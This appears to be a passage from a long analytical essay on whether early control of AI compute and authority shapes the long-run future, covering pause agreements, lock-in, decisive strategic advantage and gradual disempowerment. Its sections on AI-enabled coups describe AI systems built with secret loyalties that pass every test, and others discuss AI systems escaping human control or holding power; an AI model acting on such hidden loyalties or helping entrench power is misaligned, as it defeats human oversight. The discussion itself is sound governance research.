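A larger doubt is whether a successful breach would achieve much. In Gan's main scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The breach is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead before then, for example to attack, coerce others or entrench itself. If it cannot, the shrinking response time matters much less.

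### How compute changes the window

A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and relies entirely on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Preventing cheating then takes about 2.7 times as much inspection, and at Gan's main monitoring cost no agreement is possible at all. For a follower that learns nothing from the leader, Gan gives a formula that shows how much each chip matters. With a six-month lag it becomes

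$$T(d) = 12\log_2\left(1 + \frac{0.293 \times 2^{-d/12}}{\sqrt{k}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of months since the pause began and $k$ is the follower's compute as a fraction of the leader's. The square root is there because Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. The next table uses this formula and the 6.9-month requirement.

| Follower's compute | Catch-up time at the start | Catch-up time after a year | Agreement possible until |
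|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the leader's | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | Never |
| One half | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | Never |
| One quarter | 8.0 months | 4.4 months | Month 3 |
| One sixteenth | 13.4 months | 8.0 months | Month 15 |

Total compute grows fourfold in a year, so each fourfold advantage in compute is worth twelve months on this clock. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. If both countries spent the same share of it on research, then at the start of a pause a China six months behind would need about ten months to catch up, and an agreement would be possible for about eight months. Diffusion would shorten both periods.

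Early holdings of compute therefore matter in this model even if they do not decide who wins, because they affect how long a negotiated pause can last. More compute for the leader would allow a longer pause, but it probably also increases the leader's expected share of control in a race, which gives the follower less reason to cooperate. Gan notes that these two effects would work against each other but does not combine them.

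If the rivals are equally capable, a country that cheats has no gap to close and takes the lead at once. How long an agreement can last then depends on how large a secret lead must be before the other side cannot recover. If the lead must equal twelve months of progress at full speed, an agreement between equals can last until month 12.4. If six months of progress is enough, no agreement can start.

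### How fast the transition could go

Forecasters disagree much more about the speed of the transition than about the size of current leads. The AI Futures Project's model estimates the time from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. According to Gan, its published forecasts have medians between 9 and 18 months but 90th percentiles between 3.6 and 15.5 years, so each leaves a 10% chance that this takes several years or more.

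A six-month lead is a third of an 18-month transition but only 3 percent of one that lasts 15.5 years. The lead also matters more as a fast transition proceeds. In Gan's scenario, the leader needs about 15 of the 18 months to get halfway up the capability scale and climbs the other half in the last three. A follower that stayed six months behind would be about 29 percent of the way up when the leader reached the top.

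The length of the transition has less effect on an agreement to pause. When Gan doubles it to 36 months, the last month at which cooperation can be sustained moves only from 18.9 to 19.1, because response time depends mainly on how quickly compute grows while research is paused. In *Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. This five-year pause is far longer than any in the table of assumptions above, so it would need cheaper monitoring, growing benefits from cooperation or limits on compute.

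Other forecasts concern when the transition begins. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI will probably become like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if it keeps improving with more compute for "only a year or two longer". In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that these companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They added that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. Amodei and the letter's signatories work for companies that benefit when others expect powerful AI soon, though they made both statements to argue for restraint.

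### Attempts to lengthen the period in 2026

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for a pause, so that society would have "the option to buy time". They did not ask for a pause itself. Their request is close to Barnett's aim of keeping restraint possible, and it concerns the restraint period, while many of the year's other efforts concerned the speed of development.

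In July, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that many in the industry wanted a slower pace but no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described an apparent lull among the leading developers, without any formal agreement. After *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability, the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours on 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

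Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Smaller research projects continued, which makes up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Six weeks is about an eighth of the twelve-month catch-up time in Gan's scenario, but half of a three-month lead over a rival. A delay of this size therefore sets a company back much more against domestic competitors than it sets the United States back against China.

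Amodei also wants Congress to regulate recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that, for an initial 60 to 90 days, the proposal would bar a developer from using a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

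Such a rule would have the largest effect when development is fastest. Suppose each model helps to build the next, the first generation takes three months, and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before. Ten generations then take 13.4 months. Waiting 14 days between generations would add about four months, waiting 60 days about 18, and waiting 90 days about 27. A developer that had to wait 90 days each time could complete at most about four generations a year, however quickly the machines worked. The real effect would be smaller, because the rule covers only the new model and developers could go on working with older ones. It would also depend on who decides when a model is "much more capable", which Amodei would leave to a qualified agency.

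That agency would gain a lot of authority. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off, as Freedom Bunker reports. He also fears that regulating the largest developers would let them write the rules and keep others out. Amodei's proposal would exempt smaller companies, but large developers could still influence how the agency defines a dangerous capability. A longer period of openness could therefore also give some people new power early on, and they might be hard to remove.

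Another objection, from Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), is that Anthropic induces others to race by competing at the frontier, even though it hopes to spread good practice that way. In Gan's terms, this would strengthen the follower's reasons to advance while the leader slows. Freedom Bunker also reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

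OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, responded to Amodei's November essay within hours. They proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may be, to be raised as safety methods improve. The Chinese version of the UA.News article reports that they left open what role governments would play and what would happen to a company that broke the limit. According to the same article, competition authorities might treat an agreement among rivals to slow down as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. If not, each company can wait for a law or slow down alone, which the companies have said is hard.

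Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. In Gan's model, these controls could make a pause last longer by keeping the follower's compute low, but a follower that expects to stay weak has less to gain from joining one.

### Several windows instead of one

The restraint period seems likely to end in stages. While no catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments can concentrate on large training runs, which need thousands of chips. Once someone has trained such a model, governments would also have to control who runs it. In Barnett's account, running a model takes far fewer chips than training one and is far harder to monitor. Once someone has released the model, governments would have to control copies of it. Restraint gets harder at each stage but remains possible, so governments can still act usefully after missing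 one deadline.

Some windows for agreement may also open late. The payoffs in Gan's game assume milder risks than the scenario they accompany, in which a full-speed transition has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If governments believed that figure, the victim of a breach would at first prefer to keep waiting because joining the race would be too dangerous. The rival could then cheat safely, since the victim's threat to restart would not be credible. After 6.1 months of safety research during the pause, the risk of racing would be low enough to make the threat credible, and an agreement would be possible from then until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent, the threat would be credible immediately, but cooperation would be worth so little that it would last only a few days. An agreement in this model requires a danger large enough to justify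 monitoring but small enough that the threat to race is believable.

Political openings are less regular. The American government tolerated very few restrictions on AI for most of the year, then held back two companies' models in the summer. In September, days after the industry's leaders had agreed on the need for a coordinated slowdown, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed competition at home and abroad, profit motives and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to one. A critical juncture is supposed to relax ordinary constraints like these, but they were already limiting what the leaders could do.

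Capoccia and Kelemen's warning that old constraints return in a long juncture therefore applies to plans for a longer transition. Anthropic began selling shares to the public on 19 November, eleven days before it announced its delay, and its public shareholders may object to a longer one. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. Barnett expects the companies' political influence to grow and society to depend more on their products, which would make restraint harder each year even if it remained technically possible.

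Time can also remove constraints. Inspectors could develop cheaper methods, and halving the cost of monitoring adds about 13 months to Gan's agreement. Safety research done during a pause makes a later race less dangerous. The letter's signatories want time because the tools they ask for do not exist yet. Delay helps if these tools improve faster than political support declines, but nobody has measured either rate.

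A longer transition also reduces the direct value of present owners' holdings, because today's chips will make up a shrinking share of the world's compute. A leader in a short transition can rely largely on compute it already has or has ordered, but in a long one it has to keep winning customers, investors and permits, and its rivals have many more chances to interrupt it.

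## From a temporary lead to lasting control

A country that stays ahead throughout the AI transition still has to keep its power after rivals have caught up and its first leaders have died. According to the fifth premise, the country could do this because the arrangement it set up would sustain itself. The historical cases above lasted for decades or centuries, so anyone who expects an arrangement to last for millions of years has to explain what AI would change.

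### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) define a feature of the future as locked in at a given moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Suppose a very well-informed observer gives each of five possible world constitutions a 20 percent chance of prevailing. After a treaty, she gives one 96 percent and the others 1 percent each. The treaty has locked in that constitution, even if it includes a procedure for amendments.

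The philosopher Toby Ord had used a stricter definition in *The Precipice* (2020), where lock-in means that key aspects of civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it depends on who would make the change. A ruler who could abolish a regime with one order, but will never want to, is not stuck with it, yet the regime is as likely to last as one the ruler could not abolish. They admit that a drawback of their own definition is that it treats a rash decree and the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries as the same kind of event.

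In his Forethought essay, MacAskill calls this the best available definition of lock-in, but he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can escape, while the cases that worry him most include rulers who could change course but don't. It also suggests a society that stands still. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its form of government might change many times, and the long-run future could still depend on which country had become dominant.

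The ergodic theorem no longer applies if there is a state that society never leaves. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering such a state, it will eventually be in one. If the chance is 0.1 percent a year, the probability of having entered one is 63 percent within a thousand years and 99 percent within five thousand. But this calculation doesn't show who would choose the state. If the world entered one three thousand years from now, the holdings of compute in the 2020s might have had little influence on it. The fifth premise matters for the argument only if the people who gain power in the transition can make their own arrangement the stable one.

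### What could make control last

Finnveden and colleagues ask why past governments did not last, and whether the same causes would still apply once AI can do every task as well and as cheaply as a person.

| What has ended or changed regimes | Example | What could remove the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A single dominant power, or defence that is much easier than attack |
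| Ageing and death | Changes of leader in the Soviet Union and China | Rulers who do not age, or AI systems that preserve their aims |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | A point at which little is left to invent |
| Revolt | Soldiers or officials turn against their ruler | AI systems that replace soldiers and officials |

The most developed proposal is a constitution that AI enforces. In MacAskill's version, a dominant power trains an AI system whose goal is to uphold the constitution, and builds every military and police system to obey it. It stores copies of the model's weights in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original model to check them. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of relying on the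 Supreme Court to interpret it. Two countries could enforce a treaty this way if each could verify that the other's police and military systems would obey it. Such a system would also remove a weakness of legal authority, which is that an agency can stop enforcing a rule without repealing it.

An institution could easily preserve the text of its rules. If it keeps five copies, each with an independent 1 percent chance of an error in a given passage, the majority version of that passage has about a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong. Systems that keep learning may start to interpret the rules differently, which is harder to prevent. Majority voting among many AI systems removes random drift, but it doesn't help if the same new argument persuades all of them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting systems to an earlier state and, as a last resort, keeping them away from experiences that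 might change their values. In the extreme, an institution could halt philosophy and technological progress.

Finnveden and colleagues are confident that information can be preserved and that an already dominant institution can be defended against disruption. They are less sure that AI systems would pursue the intended goals faithfully for very long periods, and nobody yet knows how to give a highly capable system exactly the goals its makers intend. If developers never solve this problem, the lasting arrangement may have AI systems pursuing goals that no early holder of power chose. Finnveden and colleagues argue only that lasting institutions will be feasible, not that anyone is likely to build them.

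Rulers who do not die are a second possible mechanism. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But longer lives alone would probably add little, because rulers could still be overthrown. Finnveden and colleagues mention a then unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. For example, a ruler with a 5 percent chance each year of losing power to rivals or rebels and a 1 percent chance of dying lasts about 17 years on average. Without ageing he lasts 20. To last a thousand years on average, he would need to reduce the total risk to 0.1 percent a year, so he would have to deal with nearly every threat at once.

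Rulers may also be able to choose the values of the next generation. Most new minds may be AI systems whose makers chose their preferences, and parents may one day be able to do something similar for their children. MacAskill therefore expects that a dictatorship after AGI would need little surveillance, because its subjects would sincerely support it. The same power could keep a free society's moral views from changing, if those views tend to change because younger people replace older ones. People might also alter their own minds, for example by making themselves unable to doubt their religion.

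Some mechanisms would keep power in the same hands by preventing disruption. Better forecasts would reduce rulers' mistakes, and invention would slow as less remained to discover. A defensive advantage would also prevent disruption, but MacAskill acknowledges that past ones, such as those of castles and trenches, ended when attackers found new methods. He thinks defence could have a lasting advantage between stars. The first distribution of star systems might then persist, so it would matter a great deal whether people got them by arriving first, at auction or under some other rule.

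His estimate that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century is a personal judgement, and he says he is not confident that these developments will happen. The estimate would be correct if this century had a one in three chance of settling everything and otherwise settled nothing, but also if it were certain to narrow the range of outcomes slightly, reducing the standard deviation by 18 percent. Only in the first case could a few people decide the whole future within decades.

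### Escape velocity

Rulers would not need all these tools at the start. MacAskill uses "lock-in escape velocity" to describe a group that is very likely to hold power for ten years, uses that time to make another twenty years very likely, then uses those twenty to secure forty more, and so on. With this doubling, twenty periods cover about 10.5 million years. Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar process, in which a dominant group at first invests only enough to be secure for a few decades. It can put off further investment, developing the technology, and even deciding which values to preserve.

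Whether this works depends on how the risk of losing power changes. The table gives the chance that the group still holds power, if its risk of losing power in the first ten years is 5 percent.

| How the risk develops | After 310 years | After about 10,000 years | After 10.5 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same every year | 20% | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |
| 5% in every period | 77% | 60% | 36% |
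| Halves with every period | 91% | 90% | 90% |

The first row is a case of inertia, like the example of arrangements A and B. A lower constant risk would only delay the loss of power. In the second row, the yearly risk halves each time the length of the period doubles, but the group still loses power eventually. The group has a good chance of keeping power forever only in the last row, where the risks of all future periods add up to no more than 10 percent.

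The argument therefore works only if risk falls quickly. The last row assumes a remarkable degree of control, since by the twentieth period the group faces a risk of about one in ten million over more than five million years. If each period also carried a 1 percent chance of losing power to a danger the group never learns to prevent, the chance of lasting 10.5 million years would fall from 90 to 74 percent, and it would keep falling in later periods. The argument also requires that the group's own actions in power cause the fall in risk. Surveillance and loyal AI systems might reduce the danger of revolt, but they would not obviously prevent a split within the group or a slow change in its aims.

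If risk does fall this fast, opponents have to act early. In the last row, about half of all failures happen in the first ten years and three quarters in the first thirty. MacAskill expects the point of no return to come before the technology for very long control exists, and suggests that some groups may already have passed it. His example is the American founders, whose liberal values have survived in modified form for over 250 years and would persist far longer if a victorious United States built AI systems to enforce them. These values count as having lasted only if "the same values" is defined loosely.

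### Can a small lead become dominance?

A group must dominate the world before it can try to entrench its rule. To dominate the world, it would need what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will have this advantage. Its best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive. In this view, AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates, so a small lead grows. The leader then develops weapons that can disable its rivals' defences, including their nuclear forces, with little loss to itself.

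A gap grows in this way only if progress is faster than exponential. If two rivals double their capability every year and one is six months behind, the leader will always be about 1.4 times as capable. Suppose instead that the leader's first doubling takes 12 months, each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before, and the follower follows the same path some months later. The table shows the leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's.

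| Leader's progress | Follower 2 months behind | Follower 6 months behind | Follower 14 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| After 5 doublings (40 months) | 1.4 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| After 10 doublings (54 months) | 2.3 | 7.7 | 36 |
| After 15 doublings (58 months) | 7.9 | 65 | 550 |

If the acceleration continues, a six-month lead that hardly matters at first becomes overwhelming. If the acceleration stops after ten doublings because the leader hits a limit, a follower six months behind reaches the same limit six months later. The leader would then have half a year to do something its rival could not undo, such as disarming it or imposing a treaty.

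Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* applies this reasoning to economic growth. If growth accelerates for long enough after AGI, the leading country could produce more than 99 percent of world output, but only if it tried hard to. Space is another possible route to dominance, since Forethought notes that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But a country with 60 percent of the world economy might get only 60 percent of the solar system, in which case space would help it keep a dominant position but not gain one.

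Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in capability would be decisive. An actor might need AI fifteen levels ahead of its rivals', while a one-level lead gives it very little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe, who argue from the history of general-purpose technologies that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. A country with brilliant drone designs would still have to manufacture the drones, and robotics has progressed slowly. A rival that expected to be dominated could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres before the lead became decisive.

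Nuclear weapons make the last step harder. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to AGI as one in which the winner dominates the loser completely, so that the loser has no means of retaliation. The model takes this as an assumption. For comparison, it also works out when a nuclear power would strike first, which is when the prize is worth more than

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

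Here $\pi$ is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, $D$ is the damage if it doesn't, and $I$ is the cost of the attack. If $I = 1$ and $D = 100$, the prize has to be worth about 2 when $\pi$ is 99 percent, 12 when it is 90 percent, and 102 when it is 50 percent. So if an AI leader's rival has nuclear weapons, a large lead in AI is decisive only if it makes the leader almost certain to prevent retaliation. A few submarines might preserve the rival's ability to retaliate, even if its AI systems were years behind.

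Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very fast AI development, such as the intelligence explosion that is supposed to create the lead, makes people more likely to lose control of their AI systems. If that happened, no country would hold a decisive advantage, although the AI systems might.

### What the gap between the United States and China shows

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "durable lead assumption" for the belief that a short burst of speed can create a lasting lead, and regards recent experience as strong evidence against it. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and private investors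 put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI. Abiri attributes the narrowing to cheaper training, published models, security breaches and researchers who changed jobs.

Later figures vary with the test. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 percent in October. But other measures were moving the other way. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, compared the leading public models after Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 on one widely used index, while the best Chinese model scored 47. The article suggested that tighter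 chip controls and better protection against distillation might widen the gap to as much as nine months.

Estimates in months have been steadier. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven months, but estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States. By this estimate, learning from American models, methods and leaks has closed about half of the gap China would otherwise face. Chinese developers also have access to some American chips.

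The small gap is therefore evidence that a lead does not become permanent under present conditions, but those conditions could change. A leader that cut off every channel could move from the middle column of the table above towards the right-hand one. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that the channels would close by themselves once AI systems replaced human researchers, because few people would know the important secrets, no human spy could join a company staffed by AI, and a more advanced developer would be harder to hack. The commenter also thinks that even a small country could then outgrow the rest of the world, as long as others did not attack it or cut off its trade.

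A single theft of weights, however, could move the follower to the left-hand column. The theft would be most valuable just before the leader's progress accelerated, since the thief would start automated research from the same point. It would not close the gap in compute. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) predicts that strategic advantage will depend less on scarce experts and more on computing power, because AI agents can attempt a difficult problem many times. If an agent has a 0.5 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 500 attempts will produce a solution about 92 percent of the time. A rival with a tenth of the compute could make 50 attempts and would succeed about 22 percent of the time. The American advantage in compute might therefore matter more during an intelligence explosion than it has in the race to build chatbots.

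These replies show that dominance is possible, but not that it is likely. The most important assumption in the table is that AI research can keep accelerating without human researchers, and nobody has observed this happening for long. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect a century of technological progress in under a decade once AI's total cognitive labour is comparable in size to human research effort. They base this on growth rates, since human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year while AI's cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast. But they expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than fields that depend on slow experiments. Weapons that have to work against a nuclear-armed enemy require a great deal of manufacturing and testing, so they may arrive later than the capabilities shown on AI benchmarks.

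### Seizing a state from within

A group can gain lasting power without any lead over foreign rivals if it takes over its own government. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Developers could build systems with secret loyalties that pass every test and act on those loyalties only after the army has deployed them. A few people inside a company or government might also have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

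Past coups needed many people to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. Suppose a plot needs 200 people and each has a 1 percent chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 13 percent. If AI systems do the work of 180 of them, the chance rises to 82 percent. Finnveden and colleagues argue similarly that a regime already in power could not fall to a mutiny if loyal AI systems did all the essential work.

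This is the strongest reply to the doubts about decisive strategic advantage, because it makes the gap between countries largely irrelevant. The plotters only need to be ahead of the courts, soldiers and officials around them, who may have no AI of comparable ability. Institutional authority also matters more than total compute, because the outcome depends mainly on whose instructions the military systems follow. AI enforcement could entrench a dictator, but it could equally protect a constitution against one. A legislature could require military systems to refuse unlawful orders from anyone, including the head of state, and could require several independent bodies to inspect them.

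A coup would give its leaders control of only one state, however. Other states might invade, impose sanctions or do better. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the example of richer societies abroad weakened Soviet officials' faith in their own system. A regime installed by a coup would last for a very long time only if its country came to dominate the world or could defend itself indefinitely. Defending itself is easier than dominating the world, and several entrenched regimes could exist side by side. The long-run arrangement would then depend on who held power in each state when its government automated its army, which could happen many years apart in different states.

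### Holders who change their minds

Lasting control does not by itself determine what its holders will do with it. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might later give up power or reflect seriously on their values. Finnveden and colleagues think it possible that almost nobody would build an institution whose goals they could not later revise, and that most people would agree about what is good if they thought about it for long enough. If so, early holdings of power would decide who ruled in the meantime, and perhaps who suffered, but the very long-run outcome would be much the same under many different winners.

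MacAskill replies that power makes reflection less likely. People often change their moral views because others argue with them, and a dictator can avoid hearing any argument. He also thinks people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or narcissistic. Most rulers who have entrenched themselves for a short time would want to stay entrenched a little longer, whatever their values, because power helps them protect those values. An official who would otherwise welcome open debate may think it reckless to leave room for a future fascist government.

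These replies make it plausible that a single ruler would keep power, but the ruler's aims could still be hard to predict. If a dictator has a 2 percent chance each decade of a major change in aims, the chance of at least one such change over a thousand years is 87 percent. Under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, a seizure of power that leaves the eventual outcome this uncertain locks in the ruler's identity but little else. The 87 percent figure would not apply to a ruler who had altered their own mind to prevent such changes, or to an AI system built never to reconsider.

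Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few accepted sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Later generations could then revise almost any policy, but the institution's designers would still have decided who could vote, including whether the vast numbers of digital minds that might exist by then could.

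## Choice, circumstance and gradual change

The argument about early holdings assumes that choices matter unusually much during some period of the AI transition, and that whose choices matter depends on who holds compute, model weights and authority. Some scholars doubt this because they think conditions before a shock largely determine what follows it. Others think most institutions change gradually, with no decisive period. These views can be checked against American export controls on AI chips, which governments have tightened and loosened since 2022.

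### Conditions from before the shock

Antecedent conditions are the circumstances before a critical juncture that limit or shape people's choices during it. Historical institutionalists agree that these conditions matter but disagree about how much they leave to choice. As Capoccia reports, the political scientists Dan Slater and Erica Simmons argue that differences between countries that predate a shared shock, which they call critical antecedents, combine with decisions during the shock to produce different outcomes. Soifer distinguishes permissive conditions, which loosen the usual constraints and make change possible, from productive conditions, which shape the change. For example, a banking crash may let a parliament rewrite its financial laws, while the strength of the banks' lobby shapes what the new laws contain. For AI, fast progress in models could be the permissive condition, and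 holdings of compute and authority would be among the productive ones.

Acemoglu and Robinson's case of the Black Death, after which serfdom grew stronger only in Eastern Europe, is an example of antecedents affecting the outcome. To illustrate with invented numbers how a small difference can have this effect, suppose a wage cap holds only if at least 60 percent of lords enforce it, and 62 percent would do so in the East but 58 percent in the West. While workers are plentiful, wages are low everywhere and the difference has no effect. If the plague then raises the market wage by half, western workers get the whole rise and eastern workers get none.

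In this example, three in every hundred eastern lords could have broken the cap by changing their minds. A shock can magnify small differences only if the societies are near a boundary between outcomes, where small choices matter too. The Black Death case therefore leaves more room for choice than it seems to. Earlier differences between societies leave little room for choice only when they are large.

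Some effects of AI already depend on older differences between countries' laws. Nagar and Eaves cite a 2024 study which found that American social media platforms took down deepfakes reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations. This happened because American law, written with other problems in mind, had specific rules for copyright but not for privacy. China had passed rules against deepfakes in 2022, though officials often applied them poorly.

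If antecedent conditions decide the long-run outcome, early holdings of power can still shape it, because they are antecedent conditions too. But the holdings that matter would then be those in place before the transition begins, and a government that waited for the juncture before acting would find the outcome mostly settled.

Capoccia gives two examples that count against so strong a view. British demand for parliamentary reform dated from the mid-eighteenth century, but reform came only in 1832, after a series of decisions in which the politicians Peel and Wellington played a central part. In Western Europe, the Catholic Church and conservative politicians both opposed the creation of religious parties, yet their moves against liberal anticlericalism produced such parties in several countries. France had the same background conditions but no such party emerged there. The rise of these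 parties elsewhere also qualifies the second premise, since the Church and the conservatives were powerful enough to shape the outcome but neither wanted the result.

### Change without a decisive moment

Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen describe institutions that change completely without upheaval. In layering, people add new rules to old ones until the new rules matter more. A government might keep its public pension and add private accounts, for example, until most people rely on the accounts. In conversion, people keep a rule but reinterpret it to serve a new purpose. According to Capoccia, researchers have found both to be very common. If people constantly remake an institution in these ways, its founding explains little about its present form, and there is less reason to study who held power when it was founded.

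Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about AI in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the loss they describe could be permanent. They argue that humanity could lose control of its economy, culture and governments without any sudden jump in AI capabilities or any AI system seizing power. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or boycotting a company, but also because firms, armies and tax offices need them. In the United States, labour has received about 60 percent of national income for over a century. If AI does most of the work, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, and voting and boycotts lose much of their force. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits would resemble rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

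Attempts to fix one system can weaken another. A state that taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income would protect living standards, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer relied on them. Competition makes it hard to stop replacing people with AI. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human officers and officials may fall behind its rivals.

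This directly challenges the second premise, because a company or state with a great deal of compute would face the same competitive pressure as everyone else, and its leaders might have little real choice about how to use that compute. The challenge applies only if there are several competitors. A single dominant power could keep people in charge without falling behind a rival, so if a small lead can grow into dominance, the choices of whoever holds that lead still matter.

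Kulveit and colleagues argue mainly from incentives and historical analogies, and do not show that gradual disempowerment is under way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies a milder problem in real use of language models, where people come away with distorted beliefs or value judgments that are not really their own. Teams of people and AI might then outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well. This could lead to gradual disempowerment, but harm to individual users does not show that it is happening across whole economies.

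A gradual process may still have a point of no return. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the research priorities of Kulveit and colleagues include finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised. Crossing such a threshold would be a tipping point in Capoccia and Kelemen's sense, since the cause would have been building for years.

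The philosopher Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) that such scenarios include feedbacks that worsen the problem but none that slow it down. People threatened by new technology have often organised against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the screenwriters' union demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere. The European Union's labour and welfare institutions might absorb job losses better than American ones, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI.

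His historical cases show that resistance is likely, but they are weaker evidence that it works. He accepts that the direct effects of the early machine-breaking were often short-lived, and those workers lived in societies whose factories and armies still needed people. Kulveit and colleagues expect protest to lose force as that need declines.

A small model, with invented numbers, shows what the dispute depends on. Let $h$ be human influence over society, between 0 and 1. Competition erodes it at a rate $e$, and people push back:

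$$\frac{dh}{dt} = k\,h(1-h) - e$$

The pushback term is large only if people have lost something worth fighting for and still have influence to fight with. It can never exceed $k/4$. With pushback strength $k = 0.2$ and erosion $e = 0.045$ a year, pushback can match the erosion, and influence settles at 66 percent if it starts above 34 percent. If strikes and protests lose some of their force because AI can replace the strikers, and $k$ falls to 0.15, pushback can reach only 0.0375 a year. That is less than the erosion, so human influence falls from 66 percent to zero in about 53 years.

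Jedlička in effect expects $k$ to stay high, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it to fall, but neither estimates it. If people restored $k$ to 0.2 within the first 37 years of the decline, influence would recover to 66 percent. After that, influence would have dropped below 34 percent, and the same reform would come too late for it to recover.

Thirty-seven years is short compared with a permanent loss, so Capoccia and Kelemen's definition of a critical juncture might cover even this slow decline. But millions of voters, workers and managers would make the choices, and no single year would stand out. Gradual disempowerment would therefore count more against the claim that a few holders of power decide the outcome than against the claim that there is a period in which choices matter.

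### Chip export controls as a test

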